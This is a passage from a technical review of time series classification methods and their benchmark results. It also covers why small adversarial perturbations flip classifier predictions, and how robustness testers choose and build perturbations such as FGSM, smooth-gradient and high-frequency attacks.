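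Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared InceptionTime, a deep network, with HIVE-COTE, an older method, on 85 UCR datasets. InceptionTime was more accurate on 40, equally accurate on 6 and less accurate on 39, and the overall difference was not significant. It did noticeably worse on Wine and Beef, two small sets of spectra. HIVE-COTE needed more than 8 days to learn from 1,500 series of 46 points each, while InceptionTime learned from 1,500 series in an hour and from 8 million in 13 hours.

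The worst-case training time of that version of HIVE-COTE grows as $O(N^2 \cdot T^4)$ for $N$ series of length $T$, because of its shapelet search. Each series contains about $T^2/2$ stretches that could serve as shapelets, so the training set offers on the order of $N \cdot T^2$ candidates. Testing one candidate against one series means trying up to $T$ positions and comparing up to $T$ points at each. Testing every candidate against all $N$ series therefore takes on the order of $N^2 \cdot T^4$ comparisons. Doubling the number of series multiplies the work by 4, and doubling their length multiplies it by 16. Going from 1,500 series to 8 million would multiply the 8 days of training by about 28 million.

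HIVE-COTE's training time grows more slowly than the formula implies, because its code uses shortcuts. The hardware also differed, since InceptionTime ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which HIVE-COTE's code could not easily use. Later versions of HIVE-COTE sample 10,000 candidates by default instead of testing every one, with no significant loss of accuracy on the UCR datasets. The 8-day figure shows why a fast deep network mattered in 2019, but it is not an estimate of how long HIVE-COTE takes to train today.

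### ROCKET and the need for learned features

*ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) keeps the convolutions of a deep network but does not train them. It generates 10,000 filters, each 7, 9 or 11 points long, with random weights, a random dilation and a random offset added to the output. Because the dilation varies, some filters respond to fine detail and others to slow trends. A filter of length 9 with a dilation of 32, for example, spans 257 points.

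Each filter produces two features, the maximum of its output and the proportion of output values that are positive. In the earlier example, applying the filter (−1, 0, 1) to a bump gave 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0, so the maximum is 3 and the proportion is 2/8. Adding an offset of 0.5 makes the zeros positive and raises the proportion to 6/8, so the same weights now measure how much of the series is not falling. The 10,000 filters give 20,000 features for each series.

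Only the last step involves fitting. For each class, a ridge classifier finds weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot f_i)^2 + \alpha \|w\|_2^2,$$

where $f_i$ holds the features of training series $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the series belongs to the class and −1 if it does not. Coffee has 28 training series, so countless sets of 20,000 weights would fit them perfectly. The second term selects a set with small weights, and cross-validation chooses $\alpha$.

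On the 85 datasets, ROCKET's mean rank was slightly better than those of InceptionTime and HIVE-COTE, but the three did not differ significantly. Training and testing ROCKET on all 85 took 1 hour 50 minutes, with one processor core per dataset, while InceptionTime took more than 6 days on GPUs. Dempster and colleagues had developed ROCKET on 40 of the datasets, so they also ranked the methods on the other 45 alone. On those, a tree ensemble called TS-CHIEF ranked ahead of ROCKET, though again not significantly.

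This result doesn't fit well with the usual argument for deep learning, that a network succeeds because it learns the right features. With training sets this small, learning the filters had no measurable advantage over using enough random ones. Dempster and colleagues suggest that good filters may be hard to learn from so few examples, and they point to the large differences in accuracy between training runs of the same Inception network. But ROCKET still depends on design choices. Dempster and colleagues chose the range of filter lengths and the way of drawing dilations by experiment, and accuracy fell clearly when they removed dilation or the proportion of positive values.

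Pretrained encoders allow a more direct test, since their training data is far larger than any UCR dataset. *RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) compared random ROCKET features with features from pretrained encoders, using TabPFN as the final classifier for both. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It reads the labelled training rows and the unlabelled test rows together and predicts without further fitting. On 103 UCR datasets, mean accuracy was 87.4% with 100 random filters, 85.9% with Mantis, 85.1% with MantisV2 and 84.5% with MOMENT. The random filters produced only 200 features, fewer than any of the encoders, and the training data of Mantis and MOMENT had included the UCR training series.

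This is evidence against using those encoders as fixed feature extractors, not against pretraining in general, because TabPFN is also pretrained. Replacing ROCKET's ridge classifier with TabPFN, while keeping 10,000 random filters, raised mean accuracy from 88.2% to 90.0% on 92 datasets. In that experiment, the benefit of large-scale training came from the classifier rather than the features. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a stricter control, which compares each pretrained encoder with an untrained copy of the same architecture to separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture.

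### Where the comparison stands

ROCKET has several successors. MiniROCKET uses nearly fixed filters and keeps only the proportion of positive values in each filter's output, which makes it more than ten times faster than ROCKET with similar accuracy. MultiROCKET adds three more summaries of each output and also processes the differences between successive values in the series. Hydra arranges random filters in groups and counts how often each filter is the best match in its group, much as a dictionary method counts words. MultiROCKET-Hydra combines the features from MultiROCKET and Hydra.

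HIVE-COTE 2.0 has four modules: shapelets, a dictionary ensemble, an interval forest and an ensemble of ROCKET classifiers. *Bake off redux* compares HIVE-COTE 2.0 with the best method of each other kind on 30 different training/test splits of each dataset, so the accuracies are not comparable with those from the archive's original split. For two classes, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen non-member.

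| Method | How it decides | Accuracy, 112 datasets | AUROC, 112 datasets | Total training time, 142 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Several kinds combined | 0.891 | 0.968 | 264 hours |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | Random filters | 0.884 | 0.913 | 1.3 hours |
| RDST | Random shapelets | 0.876 | 0.907 | 4.6 hours |
| H-InceptionTime | Deep network | 0.876 | 0.959 | Not comparable (GPUs) |
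| WEASEL 2.0 | Word counts | 0.874 | 0.905 | 1.9 hours |
| QUANT | Quantiles over intervals | 0.867 | 0.962 | 0.2 hours |
| FreshPRINCE | Summary statistics | 0.855 | 0.958 | 30 hours |
| Proximity Forest | Flexible distances | 0.837 | 0.942 | 743 hours |
| Nearest neighbour, DTW | Flexible distance | 0.756 | 0.820 | Not listed |

HIVE-COTE 2.0 performed significantly better than H-InceptionTime, an enlarged version of InceptionTime, winning on 73 datasets and losing on 35. MultiROCKET-Hydra also beat H-InceptionTime, with 66 wins and 42 losses, but the difference was just short of significant (p ≈ 0.06). The difference between the top two methods, HIVE-COTE 2.0 and MultiROCKET-Hydra, was not significant in the paper's pairwise test (p ≈ 0.10), although HIVE-COTE 2.0 is described in the paper's conclusions as significantly better on the archive.

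Developers had tuned these methods on the same archive for years, so the researchers also assembled 30 more datasets. On these, MultiROCKET-Hydra, HIVE-COTE 2.0, RDST, QUANT and FreshPRINCE formed a top group that did not include H-InceptionTime, with no significant differences among the five.

Work from 2026 has not changed this ranking. O'Rourke and colleagues list mean accuracies of 90.0% for HIVE-COTE 2.0, 88.2% for ROCKET and 88.0% for InceptionTime on 92 datasets with at most ten classes. RocketPFN, their combination of random filters and TabPFN, also reached 90.0% and took a median of about 30 seconds on a GPU per dataset split. *Big Models, Small Gains* (2026) likewise summarises earlier comparisons as showing that specialised methods match or beat pretrained models. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), which adapts pretrained models to classification, still includes HIVE-COTE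 2.0 and MultiROCKET-Hydra among its 18 baselines.

InceptionTime does better in *TimEE* (2026), which introduces a pretrained classifier, also called TimEE. InceptionTime and TimEE tie for first place on all 128 UCR datasets, ahead of MiniROCKET, Hydra and six other pretrained models. However, the comparison omits HIVE-COTE 2.0 and ranks methods by their share of wins on AUROC, not accuracy. A ridge classifier normally outputs a label without a probability, which lowers its AUROC even when the labels are right. The table shows the same effect, with MultiROCKET-Hydra ahead of H-InceptionTime on accuracy but well behind on AUROC. Anyone who needs to rank cases by urgency or refer doubtful ones to a person has good reason to give AUROC more weight.

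### What average ranks hide

Ranks show the order of the methods on a dataset but not how far apart their scores are. On the Coffee dataset, all seven methods in the per-dataset results of O'Rourke and colleagues scored between 99.2% and 100%. Their ranks on Coffee still count as much in the average rank as those from a dataset where the methods are 20 points apart.

Mean accuracy doesn't show how methods compare on individual datasets. HIVE-COTE 2.0 and RocketPFN have the same mean, but on CinCECGTorso, a set of heart traces, HIVE-COTE 2.0 scored 99.8% and RocketPFN 88.5%. As a control, the researchers also gave TabPFN the raw values as if they were unrelated columns in a table. This had the lowest mean accuracy of the methods they tested, but it scored 96.6% on ChlorineConcentration, compared with 76.9% for HIVE-COTE 2.0.

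*Bake off redux* finds that H-InceptionTime's performance relative to the median method varies unusually widely in both directions, and attributes its middling average to the datasets where it "often performs terribly". The average doesn't show whether it will do well or badly on a particular task, but a developer can find out by testing it on that task.

Average ranks also depend on which methods are compared. In a direct comparison on the 112 datasets, H-InceptionTime beat RDST on 51 and lost on 58, yet it has the better average rank when all eight methods are ranked together. If Swelam and colleagues are right that 52 of the archive's 128 datasets do not pose a real prediction problem, a lead of one percentage point on the archive is also weak evidence that a method will do better on data from a new sensor.

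### Matching the method to the task

The number of labelled series is a reasonable place to start. *Bake off redux* gives average ranks among eight methods, where 1 is best, for training sets of different sizes:

| Training series | Datasets | HIVE-COTE 2.0 | MultiROCKET-Hydra | H-InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 42 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 5.20 |
| 100–299 | 32 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 4.20 |
| 300–699 | 47 | 3.26 | 3.17 | 4.32 |
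| 700 or more | 21 | 3.71 | 2.67 | 3.86 |

With fewer than 300 series, HIVE-COTE 2.0 is the safest first choice on this evidence, and a deep network trained from scratch is hard to justify without testing it on the data at hand. The network's position improves with more data, but so does MultiROCKET-Hydra's. The table doesn't cover training sets of hundreds of thousands of series, where learned filters should have their best chance. On satellite data, InceptionTime's accuracy kept rising as the training set grew. ROCKET trained on about a million satellite series in 1 hour 15 minutes, but Dempster and colleagues had no InceptionTime result at that size for comparison. At that scale, a developer should try both, and replace ROCKET's ridge classifier with logistic regression, which can train in small batches and also gives probabilities.

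Series length affects the rankings less consistently. H-InceptionTime ranked second of eight on series of 500 to 999 points but fifth on longer ones, where HIVE-COTE 2.0 had its clearest lead. Each of these groups has only 27 datasets. Training time does depend on length. On HandOutlines, with 2,709 points per series, ROCKET trained in under 5 minutes on one processor core and InceptionTime in just over 8 hours on GPUs. HIVE-COTE 2.0 needed almost 66 hours for its slowest dataset.

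There is less evidence for series with several channels. ROCKET handles them by giving each filter a random subset of channels and adding up the results. On 25 multi-channel datasets, *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) found no significant differences within the ROCKET family. MiniROCKET and MultiROCKET each won on 12 and tied on one, so MiniROCKET is a sensible baseline because it needs less compute. O'Rourke and colleagues found that HIVE-COTE 2.0 and RocketPFN both scored 74.7% on 20 such datasets, but they call the comparison inconclusive because there are so few datasets. A deep network's filters can learn how the channels move together, whereas ROCKET relies on drawing a useful combination by chance. Whether this advantage matters depends on the signal, and the averages may not capture it.

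QUANT and MiniROCKET are good choices when computing time is limited. QUANT trained on all 142 datasets in about 13 minutes, and *Bake off redux* suggests it as a default for exploratory work. QUANT also ranked first on the motion datasets, where H-InceptionTime ranked last. There is little reason to train a deep network before running one of these methods, since doing so adds only a few minutes and provides a baseline for judging the network.

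If someone must explain individual decisions, the type of feature may matter more than a percentage point or two of accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier shows which training series determined the label. A shapelet shows which stretch of the series matched, although a classifier that combines 10,000 shapelets is hardly easier to follow than a network. ROCKET's 20,000 random features have no meaning that a clinician or an engineer would recognise. A convolutional network's class activation map shows where in the series a score came from, but not what the network detected there.

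Summary statistics such as trend, variance and autocorrelation have names that specialists already use. In *Automatic Feature Engineering for Time Series Classification*, Renault, Lemaire and colleagues (2023) paired 11 feature tools with 9 standard classifiers on 112 datasets, and three selected pipelines ranked among the best methods. But the tools included ROCKET and its variants, so a high rank does not by itself mean that the features are readable. FreshPRINCE is a better test of named statistics because it uses nearly 800 of them. It is 3.6 percentage points less accurate than HIVE-COTE 2.0 and 2.1 points less accurate than H-InceptionTime. The 22 statistics in catch22 are far easier to inspect, but with a random forest they reach 79.5% accuracy, almost 10 points below HIVE-COTE 2.0.

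## Why a small change can flip a prediction

A small change can flip the prediction for a series exactly when a decision boundary is nearby, so explaining a network's sensitivity means explaining why the boundary is so close. People often blame "sharp decision boundaries", which can mean that the boundary lies close to the data, that the probabilities change steeply at the boundary, or that the boundary is strongly curved. The first meaning only restates the sensitivity. Steep probabilities do not affect which perturbations succeed, and a boundary does not have to be curved to be close, since a perfectly flat one can lie near every series in a dataset.

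### Steep, close or curved

The invented coffee sample had scores of 2.0 for Robusta and 1.0 for Arabica, which gave Robusta a probability of 0.73. Suppose a developer multiplies every score the network produces by 10. The sample now scores 20 and 10, and its probability of Robusta rises to 0.99995. At the boundary, the probabilities change ten times as steeply. But the boundary consists of the series whose top two scores are equal, and multiplying equal scores by 10 leaves them equal, so no predicted label changes and the same perturbations still flip predictions.

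The multiplication does change the gradient of the loss, which many people use as a measure of sensitivity. With two labels, the size of this gradient equals the size of the margin's gradient times the probability of the wrong label. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the margin's gradient 10 times larger, but reduces the probability of Arabica, the wrong label, from 0.27 to 0.000045. The loss gradient therefore becomes about 600 times smaller, and the network looks much safer although its boundary has not moved. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues likewise note in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that rescaling a network's weights changes its loss under attack but not its decisions.

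A curved decision boundary can make a prediction easier to flip, because a boundary that bends towards a series is closer to it than a linear estimate suggests. Curvature is not necessary, though, since the model in the example below has a flat boundary and small weights and is still easy to fool.

### The distance to the boundary

Let $m(X)$ be the margin of a series $X$, and let $g_t$ be the rate at which the margin changes as the value at point $t$ increases. For a small change $\delta$,

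$$m(X+\delta) \approx m(X) + \sum_t g_t\,\delta_t.$$

Under an L∞ budget ε, each $\delta_t$ can be anything from −ε to ε. The margin falls most if every $\delta_t$ has size ε and the opposite sign to $g_t$. Each point then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|g_t|$, and the total fall is ε times $\|g\|_1 = \sum_t |g_t|$, the L1 norm of the gradient. The label changes once the fall equals the margin, so the distance to the boundary is about

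$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m(X)}{\|g\|_1}.$$

Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives $m(X)/\|g\|_2$. With more than two labels, a tester repeats the calculation for each rival label and takes the smallest result, because the boundary with the second-highest-scoring label is not always the nearest. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the norm by 10, so the distance stays the same.

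In a linear classifier with two labels, the margin is a weighted sum of the values in the series. Suppose a series has 500 points, the length of a FordA recording, and a margin of 0.3, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The L1 norm of the weights is 500 × 0.01 = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 0.3/5 = 0.06 per point. If the series is z-normalised, shifting each value by 6% of a standard deviation in the direction that lowers the margin is enough to reach the boundary. A shift of 0.1 per point in that direction lowers the margin by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2, which flips the prediction. The same shift at a single point lowers the margin by only 0.001.

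The formula is exact for a linear classifier. A network built from convolutions, ReLUs and averages is piecewise linear, so the formula holds until the change switches some ReLU on or off. The gradient is then different, and a change smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ may flip the prediction. The formula therefore only estimates the distance to the decision boundary.

### Why random noise seldom reaches it

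Random changes mostly cancel, as with the invented coffee sample. If each of the 500 points moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the resulting change in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √500, or about 0.022. The margin must fall by 0.3 to flip the label, which is more than 13 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of that is below 1 in 10³⁹. A change of just over 0.06 per point is enough to flip the label if every point moves in the direction that lowers the margin.

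Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a more general result. The team is led from King's College London and includes Desmond Higham of the University of Edinburgh. They consider an input with $n$ values at an L2 distance $d$ from a flat boundary, and noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around it, with $r$ at least as large as $d$. The chance that the noise changes the label is at most

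$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer:

| Noise radius | Bound for 24 points | Bound for 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the distance | 1.6% | 3 in 10³² |
| 5 times the distance | 31% | 1 in 54,000 |
| 10 times the distance | 44% | 4% |

A noise test can therefore be informative on a very short series, but on a series of 500 points it gives almost no information about the distance to the boundary unless the noise is many times larger than that distance. The theorem also holds without large gradients. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because a network's output can change very quickly as its input changes.

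Their experiments are all on images. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and for the typical pair an attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then gave each of those images 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.6% of the images changed label even once. At ten times the size, 41% did.

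Heart traces show the same contrast between random noise and adversarial changes. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on single heartbeats of 187 values, scaled to a maximum of 1. White noise of up to 0.05 per value lowered its accuracy from 93.83% to 93.18%, but a PGD attack with the same limit lowered it to 1.56%. With white noise of up to 0.3, six times that limit, accuracy was still 74.31%.

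A noise test can fail to reveal the weakness even if the gap between the classes is small. Sutton and colleagues also analyse a case with no gap, where the two classes meet at the boundary. Random noise then flips labels at a rate that does not fall to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The noise test is more misleading for a classifier that keeps typical inputs a short distance from its boundary, because the classifier passes the test but still fails under an aimed change slightly larger than that distance.

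The cancellation also depends on the noise being independent from point to point, but sensor disturbances such as slow drift are not independent. Suppose that in the 500-point example both the noise and the weights keep the same sign for 50 points at a time. The sum then has only 10 independent terms, each 0.05 or −0.05, and a standard deviation of 0.16. The margin of 0.3 is now less than two standard deviations, so ordinary drift could flip the label without anyone searching for a harmful change. A test with white noise alone would miss this risk too.

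### When longer series are easier to fool

If the 500-point series grows to 1,000 points while the margin and the size of each weight stay the same, the distance to the boundary halves to 0.03. If the weights also halve in size, the distance stays at 0.06. Predictions on longer series are therefore easier to flip only if the L1 norm of the margin's gradient grows faster than the margin.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the effect of a worst-case change on an untrained network grows with the square root of the input's length, while the size of the output does not. Developers usually start a layer with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit, to keep outputs at a steady size from layer to layer. But $n$ weights of that size have an L1 norm of about $\sqrt{n}$, so a worst-case change has more effect when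 the input is longer. The proof covers convolutional and fully connected networks with ReLUs. It assumes that the weights average zero and are independent between layers, and that every input value reaches the output through equivalent paths.

Those assumptions fail once training begins, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, which is like recording the same signal at a higher sampling rate. Accuracy stayed the same, but gradients and vulnerability still grew with the square root of the number of input values. Strong adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

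Most networks for time series break one of the assumptions because they end in global average pooling. Averaging $T$ values gives each a weight of $1/T$, much smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that if averaging alone reduces each channel to a single number, the growth with input size disappears in an untrained network. The FCN reduces its channels this way, but the proof does not cover the shortcuts in ResNet and InceptionTime. In trained image networks, average pooling made attacks harder than max pooling or skipping positions did, but the benefit was smaller than the theorem predicts because training raised the gradients about tenfold.

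Averaging can also shrink the margin. The filter (−1, 0, 1), followed by a ReLU, gave an average of 0.75 for a bump of height 3 in a series of 8 points. In a flat series of 80 points, the same bump gives only 0.075. Suppose a flat series has no bump but contains a shallow wave that repeats 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1. Half of the filter's outputs are 0.2, and the ReLU sets the negative other half to zero. The average is therefore about 0.1, which is higher than the bump's average even though the bump is 30 times as high as the wave. Even random signs would give about 0.05, because the ReLU removes the negative outputs that would have cancelled the positive ones. A network can learn to prevent this by subtracting an offset of 0.2 before the ReLU, which eliminates the wave and hardly affects the bump. In a network that has not learned such an offset, a small perturbation can easily imitate or mask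 a brief event in a long recording.

Results on real series are consistent with longer series being easier to attack, but they don't isolate the effect of length. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that networks were harder to fool on short UCR series. Ma and Liang attacked standard networks on two heart datasets with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Accuracy fell from 93.83% to 76.34% on heartbeats of 187 values, and from 79.56% to 0.44% on recordings with eight leads and 33,792 time points. But the second network had a different design and was trained on 5,905 recordings, compared with 70,043 heartbeats for the first, so length may explain only part of the difference.

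### Filter length and local detail

A filter's sensitivity to small changes depends more on the weights it learns than on its length. InceptionTime's filters have up to 40 weights, compared with at most 8 in the FCN. With the usual starting weights, a filter's L1 norm grows with the square root of its length, so a worst-case change can move a 40-point filter's output twice as far as a 10-point filter's. Training can reverse this difference. A 40-point filter that has learned to take a plain average has weights of 1/40 and an L1 norm of 1, so a change of 0.1 per point moves its output by at most 0.1, and rapid zigzags cancel almost completely.

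In the University of Adelaide preprint *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that the networks are vulnerable because they rely more on local detail than on global shape. They attacked five networks on all 128 UCR datasets. Their basic attack, SWAP, is designed to raise the second-ranked label above the first. They compared it with a version that favours high-frequency changes and one that penalises the L2 size of the change.

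| Attack on their version of InceptionTime | Success rate | Mean L2 size of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 0.736 | 1.060 |
| SWAP with a size penalty | 0.735 | 0.935 |
| SWAP favouring high frequencies | 0.738 | 0.740 |

Favouring high frequencies hardly affected how often the attack succeeded, but it made the successful changes 30% smaller. The pattern was similar for the other four networks. The size penalty alone reduced the changes by 12%, so part of the gain may come from adding any constraint on the perturbation. Oddly, the high-frequency version found smaller changes than the version designed to minimise size, which suggests that the size penalty was too weak or that its search stopped too early. A cleaner test would confine the change to high or low frequencies at a fixed size and compare the success rates.

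Two other results in the same preprint are hard to reconcile with its argument. If the networks were vulnerable mainly because of fine detail, smoothing the input should remove most of that vulnerability. But SWAP still succeeded on 69.3% of series with a Gaussian filter, compared with 73.6% without it. The researchers also describe TS2V, a network they regard as better at using global information, as more resistant to attack. Yet SWAP succeeded against it 65.1% of the time, compared with 58.0% against MACNN, which they group with the lighter models.

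High-frequency changes may also appeal to an attacker because people are less likely to notice them. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes SFAttack, a 2025 attack that limits its changes to high frequencies and the most informative short segments to make them stealthier.

### Why the boundary is close

Small changes can also flip the predictions of classifiers that are not deep networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) presents attacks on classical and deep classifiers, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cite earlier work that fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier using dynamic time warping as its distance measure on one simulated dataset. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained layers, so the way deep networks learn cannot fully explain the problem. Most proposed explanations come from research on images,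 and the evidence from time series is uneven.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave almost linearly around each input, so many tiny effects add up, as in the 500-point example. If so, a single gradient step should do almost as much harm as many small ones, and experiments on time series give this fairly direct support. In Han's tests of InceptionTime, the one-step attack caused 87% as much accuracy loss as PGD, which takes many steps. In tests of ResNet by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, one step caused about three-quarters of the loss from repeated steps. The networks are not exactly linear, since repeated steps did more harm, and a stronger attack than either team used might widen the gap.

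Near-linearity also implies that reducing the gradient relative to the score should make a network's predictions harder to flip. Ma and Liang trained their heartbeat network with a penalty on the L1 norm of the correct label's gradient divided by the size of that label's score. This is close to the inverse of the distance formula, except that it uses a single score in place of the margin. On its own, this penalty could be reduced without moving the boundary, for example by adding 10 to every score. Their training loss prevents this by pulling the correct score towards 1 and the others towards 0. Accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.05 rose from 1.56% to 86.00%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss and added a term that rewards a large margin, so the gradient penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

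Another explanation is that networks learn features that are predictive but fragile. Suppose every Arabica spectrograph had a regular ripple of height 0.05 that Robusta spectrographs lacked. A network could label every sample correctly from the ripple alone, but a change of 0.05 per point could add or erase it. The decision boundary would be close to the samples because the network had learned a real difference between the classes, and more training series would only reinforce its reliance on that difference.

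The closest evidence from time series comes from Li and colleagues, who found that small, rapid changes are effective but did not test whether the detail those changes alter helps to predict the label. A second network could be trained only on perturbed series, each paired with the wrong label the first network gave it. If the second network labelled unaltered series better than chance, the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

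A third explanation is that the training set is too small to determine where the boundary should go, which is plausible given the size of UCR datasets. Suppose a linear classifier with 286 weights is trained by gradient descent on the 28 Coffee series. Every update is a weighted sum of the training series, so training can adjust the weights in at most 28 independent directions. In the other 258 or more, the weights keep their random starting values. Those values don't affect the classifier's output on the training series, but a perturbation along these directions can change its output. Starting from zero or penalising large weights would reduce the problem. A convolutional network is also better constrained than this linear classifier, because it applies the same filters to hundreds of windows in each series.

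Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw signs of something similar in deep image networks. As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and they suggest that networks may revert to their initial behaviour away from the training data. The last small gains in test accuracy came with a large increase in vulnerability, so stopping training early worked as a defence. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained their ResNet for 1,500 passes through each training set. A developer can easily check whether fewer passes would have moved the boundary further away by saving the network at intervals and attacking each copy.

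For time series, the evidence on how the amount of data affects robustness is mostly indirect. Ma and Liang attribute part of the difficulty on their longer heart dataset to having few labelled recordings, but they did not vary that number while holding everything else fixed. More labels are not always needed to improve robustness, however. Fink and colleagues had only 1,689 labelled windows for the CERN network, and they made it harder to fool by using adversarial training to move the boundary away from those windows.

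## Deciding which perturbations to test

Fink and colleagues measured the CERN network's gain only on the kinds of change they had chosen to test, so it may not extend to others. Before running any attack, a tester therefore has to turn "small" into a perturbation set, and can do so in five steps:

1. **Source.** Name what causes the change. Electronic noise, a loose cable, a drifting clock and a dishonest seller all alter a recording differently.
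2. **Channel.** Say where the change enters. A loose cable affects one channel, while a shaking floor affects every sensor standing on it.
3. **Size.** Measure the source and state its size in physical units, such as volts or metres per second squared.
4. **Shape over time.** Say whether the change is a spike, a slow drift, a hum, a shift in time or independent noise at every point.
5. **Point in the processing chain.** Say whether the change happens before or after filtering, digitising, normalisation and padding.

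Many published attacks specify only the size, with a limit borrowed from image research.

### Why limits from image research fit badly

A slight change in brightness at every pixel leaves a photograph looking the same. People usually view a time series as a line on a plot, where a change in value moves the line. A z-normalised series lies mostly between −2 and 2. On a plot of that range 400 pixels tall, adding a zigzag between +0.1 and −0.1 turns the line into a band about 20 pixels tall. *SWAP* (2023), which introduced the attack of that name, compares FGSM on images and time series and finds the changes generally less noticeable in images.

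Single-point changes suit time series even less. Some attacks on images alter just one pixel, which few viewers would notice. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Time series adversarial attacks* that fooling a network by changing one value in a series takes an extreme value, which stands out on the plot. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compare altering one point of a series to altering a whole row or column of an image in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*.

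Attacks based on the sign of the gradient also leave a recognisable pattern. FGSM moves every point up or down by ε. If the gradient at six neighbouring points is 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, −0.01, −0.02, −0.01 and ε is 0.1, the change is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, which is a square wave. A step of the same L2 size along the gradient itself would be 0.16, 0.05, 0.11, −0.05, −0.11, −0.05, which varies in size from point to point. BIM repeats the sign steps but clips the total change at ±ε, so the pattern remains. Pialla and colleagues attribute the sawtooth shapes they saw to this clipping.

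In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues described FGSM noise on a heart trace as imperceptible, but the 2023 paper, which he also co-wrote, describes the patterns as sometimes easy to spot.

The evidence is still thin, since neither Pialla's team nor Gu's reports a test with human viewers. Pialla and colleagues trained a small FCN to distinguish altered series from originals, but for BIM it was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) cites another method that detected FGSM and BIM changes with up to 97% accuracy on UCR datasets.

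How visible a perturbation is matters only if somebody looks at the recordings and would act on what they see. A spike from a loose cable is obvious on a plot, but it still reaches the classifier if nobody is watching. A tester worried about faults should therefore choose perturbations that could happen, including ones a person would easily notice.

### Smooth changes

To avoid sawtooth patterns, Pialla and colleagues designed the smooth gradient method (SGM), which looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

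$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(X), f(X+\delta)\big) + \alpha\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|\delta_t-\delta_{t+1}|.$$

The first term rewards moving the network's probabilities away from their original values, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$. The second penalises the size of the change to the input, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring points.

In attacks on InceptionTime across all 128 UCR datasets, SGM succeeded about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1, and its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. However, the same attack without the smoothness term succeeded more often on almost every dataset, so requiring smoothness excludes some perturbations that would fool the classifier. A small FCN detected SGM perturbations only 54.5% of the time.

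One series from Beef, a dataset of food spectra, shows how poorly a perturbation's L2 size measures its visibility. Pialla and colleagues plotted several attacks on this series. Their own attack, SGM, made the largest change in L2 but was the only one they judged invisible to the naked eye.

Smooth changes are a reasonable model of temperature drift or a slow sway in a sensor's mounting, but they leave out spikes, dropouts and rapid electronic noise. The penalty on jumps doesn't favour gradual changes over sudden ones, because a sudden step of 0.1 and a gradual rise of 0.1 over 50 points both add 0.1 to the sum. To measure smoothness afterwards, Pialla and colleagues used the average of $(x_{t-1}-2x_t+x_{t+1})^2$, which is larger for the sudden step. A tester who wants only gradual drift should limit that average or build the change from slow waves.

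A smooth perturbation can also change the true class of a series. Pialla and colleagues checked for this on about 20 datasets with a DTW nearest-neighbour classifier. On most datasets, the classifier usually gave a series the same label before and after the attack. On three, it assigned every altered series to a single class, and the researchers concluded that the attack had changed the true class.

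That conclusion is too strong, because small changes can make a nearest-neighbour classifier mislabel a series too. The labels in GunPointOldVersusYoung, one of the three datasets, record whether the actor was young or old. Altering a recording doesn't change the actor's age, but it may remove the evidence of it, and then no classifier could be expected to get the label right. A tester needs to keep the perturbations small enough to preserve that evidence, and an expert who knows the signal can judge how small better than a second classifier can.

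### Short segments and high frequencies

SFAttack, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, concentrates the change on a discriminative segment and removes its slow components. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient that raises the score of a similar class, instead of raising the loss in general.
2. It splits the gradient into the part inside the class's best shapelet and the part outside. It rescales each part to an L2 size of 1, then multiplies the outside part by 0.1.
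3. It breaks the result into waves with a discrete cosine transform and deletes the slowest quarter of them.
4. It rescales what remains to its previous L2 size and adds a small multiple of it to the series.

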